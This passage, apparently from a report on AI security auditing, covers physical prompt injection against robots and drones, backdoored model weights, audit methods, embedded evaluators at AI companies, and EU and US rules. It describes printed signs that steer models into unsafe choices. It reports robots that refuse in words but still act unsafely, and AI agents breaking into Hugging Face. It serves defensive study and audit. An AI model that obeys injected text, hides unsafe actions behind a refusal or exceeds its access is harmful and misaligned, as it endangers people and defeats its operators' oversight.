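An attacking model first proposes short phrases and learns from the failures. A second search then tries combinations of phrases and colours, focusing on those that work best. The wording mattered most, but the colours also helped. In the drone landing test with GPT-4o, the colours raised the success rate from 25.5% to 72.8%.

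The table gives the share of images on which the model chose the attacker's answer. The first three rows use images that the search had not seen:

| Test | Images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | Simulator | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | Simulator | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
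| Car decides what to do in traffic | Real driving photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | Its own camera | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the route | Its own camera | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the answer the attacker wanted even when no sign was present, so its results overstate the effect of the attack. In a separate test, a simulated drone flew the whole landing. It always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

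UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that printed signs overrode a small car's navigation in a university corridor. Its percentages measure the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o's response mentioned that the car could hit something but still told it to go forward because of the sign. A bumper switch wired directly to the motor could have cut the power regardless of the model's instruction.

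A newer study, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), used photographs of a robot arm's workspace, a table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note. Three models were asked to plan a sorting task from the photographs. Across 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused the kind of error the attacker wanted. No robot arm moved during the tests, and the worst outcome was usually fruit in the wrong basket.

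In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had read the text and acted on it. Covering all text in the image stopped every attack. That would suit a robot that sorts fruit, but not one that has to read medicine labels. Burbano and colleagues similarly note that cars sometimes need to obey a road worker's handwritten sign.

Both studies used models that suppliers have since replaced, and injections succeed less often in text-based tests of newer models. The results show that a sign can affect a model's decision, but they don't measure how often this would happen with a robot on sale today. Researchers carried out the AI attacks described here and harmed no one, whereas the Therac-25 and the CrowdStrike update did real damage without an attacker.

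### Shared flaws and weights nobody can recall

Robots can also share ordinary flaws. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the Unitree G1 humanoid. When an owner set up its Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, the robot ran part of the typed text as a command, much like the webmail's faulty search box. An attacker could use this to take full control of the robot. The encryption keys meant to protect the connection were identical on several Unitree models, including four-legged ones.

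One discovery therefore applied to a whole range of robots, but an attacker had to be close enough to each one to connect over Bluetooth. A flaw can affect far more devices than an attacker can reach in a day. The lead researcher works for Alias Robotics, a robot security firm that has a stake in such findings, though the team also called the G1's security architecture the most mature it had seen in a commercial robot.

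Robots that run different models may not share a weakness. One of Samarakoon and colleagues' notes worked in 86% of trials with GPT-4o and 2% with Qwen. If a company runs every robot on one model, a note that works on one may work on all of them.

A poisoned model could spread a flaw in the same way. Gong and colleagues describe several backdoors in robot models. Most require control over training, so they are harder to carry out than printing a sign. But if the poisoned weights are public, every operator who downloads them gets the backdoor.

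Fiat Chrysler could write to the owners of its cars, but a developer who publishes weights may not know who has copies and can't force anyone to delete them. The developer therefore can't guarantee that every flawed copy is replaced, although careful operators can switch to a corrected model. But local weights also don't change until the operator changes them, so an operator who tests each new version first is less exposed to a bad update from the supplier.

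### One instruction in three products

The four effects are easier to weigh with numbers. Suppose a hostile web page tells a model to run whatever it controls at full power. The page reaches a chat service with no tools, a home assistant that controls a boiler, and a warehouse robot with a physical speed limiter. A rough estimate of the harm is:

`harm = devices reached per day × chance of success × harm per success × days until repair`

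The figures below are invented to show the method. They use the same 1% chance of success throughout, so that only the effects of decoupling differ:

| Product | Devices reached per day | Successes per day | Harm per success | Days until repair | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $0.10 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Home assistant | 100,000 | 1,000 | $5 | 10 | $50,000 |
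| Robot with the limiter | 200 | 2 | $500 | 30 | $30,000 |
| Robot without the limiter | 200 | 2 | $10,500 | 30 | $630,000 |

The chat service reaches the most people, but the attack only wastes a little of their time. In the homes, each successful attack wastes some fuel. This low estimate of the harm assumes the boiler has its own overheating cut-out, which works even if the assistant keeps sending requests for heat.

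With the limiter, a hijacked robot might damage some goods and block an aisle. Without it, under the estimate's assumptions, one in 100 successful attacks injures someone at a cost of $1 million, which adds an average of $10,000 per successful attack. Removing this one physical part makes the total 21 times as high, although the model and the attack are the same.

Repair time affects the total just as much. If the home assistant's supplier needed one day instead of ten, the total would fall to $5,000. If it needed four months, the total would be about $600,000, close to the total for the robot without a limiter.

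But an average can hide the worst case. A company shouldn't treat a serious injury as equal to 200,000 wasted cups of heating, so the audit report should give the worst plausible outcome alongside the total. Successful attacks may also come in clusters, as they can with hostile emails, and two hundred robots stopping or speeding up at once is a different problem from two a day.

### What to examine beyond the model

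An auditor of a robot has to follow the path from the input text to the motors. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) traced this path on paper for a robot that uses a cloud-served model. They found six places where data crosses a trust boundary, including the user's screen, an outside camera and the wireless link to the robot. Conventional attacks, altered images and prompt injection could occur at the same crossing, so separate teams might each miss part of an attack. On one route from the user's request to the motors, nothing independently checked the meaning of the robot's plan.

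Robots may also pass instructions to each other. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) found that an injection could spread from one agent to others through the parts of the prompt they shared. A test of one robot alone would miss this spread.

The auditor should then find out whether each safeguard is software or hardware. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes control software that checks commands against limits on speed, force and distance from people. These checks are valuable, but an attacker who can falsify the sensor readings they rely on may get a dangerous command past them. A hardware interlock with its own sensor doesn't depend on those readings.

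A safeguard called an "interlock" can still depend on software. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that an AI agent operates. Its control software sensibly applies the same interlocks to the agent as to a person at the control panel. But someone who could change that software might remove the interlocks, and the researchers had not tested them against deliberate attacks.

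To test a speed limiter, the auditor can replace the model with a script that requests a forbidden speed, then measure how fast the robot moves. The auditor should run the test on the real machine, with people kept clear, and check whether an over-the-air update can raise the limit. If it can, the limit depends on software and deserves less trust.

A working speed limiter does not prevent every harm. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) points to attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped. A stopped robot may be harmless in an aisle but dangerous in front of a fire exit. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that the same action can be safe or harmful depending on the physical situation, and that a series of safe steps can add up to an unsafe result. The auditor therefore has to vary the load, the floor and the position of people, as well as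 the wording of the attack.

Auditors should record what the machine did. Gong and colleagues found that tests of defences often check only the model's answer, such as whether it refused. They also describe robots that refuse in words but carry out the unsafe action anyway.

Finally, the auditor needs to know how the company would repair every machine. This requires a list of which devices share the same model, keys and update channel, and a trial repair in which some devices are switched off or unable to start. For downloaded weights, the company should record every robot that has a copy and keep an earlier version it trusts, because the publisher may have no way to warn it.

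## Independent auditors, standards and law

The company with the mail assistant can test its own application, but it can't inspect the model it rents or the model's training data. Its customers can check even less. Both rely on other people's findings, which are more trustworthy if those people could examine whatever they wanted and had no reason to hide bad news.

### Who sets the terms of an audit

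An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the scope, who pays, what access the auditor gets and who may publish the results. A company can give up control of one of these and still control the outcome. For example, a company whose AI product includes a tool that sends contracts might let an outside firm publish all its findings but limit the test to the chat window. Customers would then get an accurate report that doesn't cover the tool.

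| Arrangement | Who chooses the scope | Who pays | What the testers can see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | The company | The company | Much of what their colleagues see | The company |
| Hired testing firm | The company, in a contract | The company | What the contract allows | Usually only the company |
| University labs in Microsoft's alliance | Each lab | Microsoft, through a gift | Microsoft has announced no special access | Each lab |
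| Government institute | The institute, within a voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | What the agreement allows | The institute, within the agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the areas open to it | METR takes no payment for the work | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR, after limited redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, beforehand | METR, at least, takes no payment | Selected models, records and staff | The assessors, with more restrictions |

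A hired firm brings methods that the company's staff may not know, but it also wants to be hired again. The company can't give the firm access that the company itself lacks. For example, a firm testing the mail assistant could read the application's code, but only the model's supplier could let it examine the weights.

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in late July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. One recipient, NYU (2026), reports receiving $25,000. If every lab received the same amount, the total would be $450,000. Microsoft doesn't require particular results in return, so the labs can pursue awkward questions, but funding their research does not amount to an audit of Copilot.

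The alliance also includes a network of specialists who can join red teaming when Microsoft's staff don't know a language or technical field. That could help, since Microsoft's testers have already broken into one product with prompts in a language rare in training data. It is unclear from the announcement who will set the scope of these tests or whether the specialists may publish what they find. For now, this part of EXTRA looks more like help for the internal red team than a check on it.

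Government institutes don't depend on the companies they test for income. But Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements, so a company can still limit what they see. In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent. An attacker who also hijacked the agent could have exploited them to control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

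### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months and can see how the company trained and tested a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators and give them the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may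 also work for other companies.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object to a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies do give it access to their models. It has also questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report, while agreeing that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

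Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

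*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

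### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the other three as Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

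The terms give the assessors real but limited freedom to publish. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

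Thezvi argues that these pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read internal staff chat, they can talk to only some employees, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "deep access", including to source code and training data. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an assessor can examine one training run in detail without seeing much of the rest of the company.

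Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to assessors. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the remaining staff may now hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem.

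None of the announced work at OpenAI audits a product for injection or poisoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing the part of a risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. A model could do well in all of these assessments and still follow instructions in a hostile email. Faculty's planned work at Anthropic may be closer to what the mail assistant's owners need, because it includes adversarial testing.

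### What ETSI and NIST ask for

A standard gives auditors a shared list of requirements. ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company can conform without following any of the recommendations.

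The standard is more specific about poisoning than about injection. Developers who train on public data must document where the data came from and how they used it, because they may discover poisoned data only after training. They should also record each web page's address and when they collected it, so they can check whether their training data includes a page later found to be poisoned. They must publish hashes of any model components they pass on, so customers can detect a swapped file.

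ETSI defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets. This definition excludes a false note in the assistant's memory and a false bank account in the shared folder. Other provisions could still help with both, such as the recommendation that operators be able to restore a known good state.

The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of the numbered provisions do. Some general requirements still cover it. Developers must design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and give it only the permissions it needs on other systems. An auditor could cite the permissions requirement against a mail assistant that can send files to any address. Developers must also tell the companies that operate their systems about threats the developers can't resolve, and those companies must tell their users. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so every supplier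 of agents that read outside text arguably has to give its customers this warning.

The standard requires security testing before release, but only recommends using independent testers and repeating the security testing after a major update. It does not specify a number of attempts or a maximum attack success rate. A company that tested its agent with ten old attacks could conform, as could one that hired people to attack its agent for a month.

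The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, has written more about the attacks themselves. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers direct and indirect prompt injection and several kinds of poisoning. It gives auditors definitions and known mitigations, but no requirements that a company could meet or fail to meet.

NIST is also adapting its catalogue of ordinary security controls to AI. In August 2025, it proposed separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents, citing indirect injection and poisoned models among the threats. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another rule requires it.

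### Why a certificate doesn't show that a product resists attack

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, review its results and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as the origin of data and the testing of AI systems, and the organisation explains which ones it applies. An outside body can then certify the management system.

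The company could earn this certificate with the flaw still in place, as with ISO/IEC 27001 and the webmail's faulty search box. It might have identified prompt injection as a risk, discussed it at the required meeting and decided to accept it.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. For the mail assistant, the accountants might sample changes to the system prompt and check that a manager approved each one. The approved prompt could still fail against a well-written injection, and the criteria don't require the accountants to test for that.

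These documents are more useful against poisoning, because certifiers and accountants check records of changes and controls over who can publish a new version. In the LiteLLM case, an assessor who asked where the company kept its publishing passwords might have noticed the problem.

A customer who receives a certificate should therefore also ask for the results of security tests. If the supplier shares only a SOC 2 report, the customer learns something about the supplier's discipline but very little about how its agent reacts to a hostile email.

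### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to resist injection and poisoning. It requires AI systems that the act classes as high-risk to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. Hidden text that changes a system's output fits the article's wording, though the article doesn't name prompt injection.

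The high-risk uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the article applies to the recruiter's CV-scoring system but normally not to a general mail assistant.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Even then, developers of most listed systems will assess their own compliance. Outside assessment will mainly apply to certain biometric systems and to products that already need it.

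The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, whether or not they use AI. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026:

| Report on a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning to the authorities | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available |

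The act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a prompt injection flaw. The deadline for the final report is easy to apply to a flaw in the webmail's search box, because one patch fixes it. For the mail assistant, blocking a phrase might count as a mitigating measure, so the manufacturer could file its final report while a reworded email still worked as an attack.

The act's main duties, including secure design and vulnerability handling, start on 11 December 2027. The act generally does not cover a service that customers use only through a browser, but it does cover an installed program and the remote processing that program needs. Two mail assistants with the same model and flaw could therefore have different reporting duties.

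### US law and the White House accord

Some US state laws deal with disasters far larger than the theft of one company's contracts. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

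California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report misconduct. Such a register could help customers avoid dishonest auditors, but enrolment doesn't show that an auditor can write good test attacks.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but leaves them to choose one and agree the terms. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which suggests that a voluntary promise can have some effect.

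The legal position may change. In October, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Thezvi considers it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts it would be better than no bill because it would override so much state law. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general cited 80 incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as evidence of a "loss of control". A lawsuit can hold a company to account, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

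### Should the law require outside audits?

Supporters of compulsory audits can point to the restrictions companies seek when they write the terms themselves. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. METR later negotiated good terms with Anthropic, but a less well-known evaluator might have had to accept worse.

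*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the evidence of AI's risks had become undeniable. A law could require every supplier to face the same attacks with the same number of attempts, which no single company can arrange alone. The attacks' success rates would then be comparable across suppliers.

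Opponents can reply that the methods aren't ready. If a law had named an injection benchmark in 2024, companies might now be paying for a test that their newest models nearly always pass. A required pass rate would also encourage developers to train on the test. These are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark into law, but they are weaker reasons to oppose outside testing, because a law could let the auditor choose and revise the attacks.

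Secrecy also makes audits difficult, because to judge a risk an evaluator may need information that a company considers a trade secret. The companies worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, and they have discussed having staff watch the evaluators work. But auditors of ordinary software handle similar problems with confidentiality agreements and delayed publication, so secrecy mostly affects how much of an audit becomes public and when.

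The risk of false assurance is harder to answer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. He still thinks six evaluators are better than none. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

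A legal duty to audit AI products could make this problem worse if it came too quickly. Only a handful of small groups do these audits now. If thousands of products needed one, new firms would appear, and many companwould pick the cheapest one willing to sign. Customers would then get reports that sound more reassuring than a SOC 2 report but are not much more useful.

It seems more sensible to start with a narrow duty, which could apply to agents that read text from strangers and can also send private data or move money. A body funded by a levy on suppliers could assign the testers, which would deal with the conflict of interest that Anthropic admits in paying Accenture. Each public summary would give the number of attempts, the tools and safeguards that were switched on, and anything the testers asked to examine but couldn't. Apollo and METR have already won the right to explain such limits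 in public, so companies can evidently accept this.
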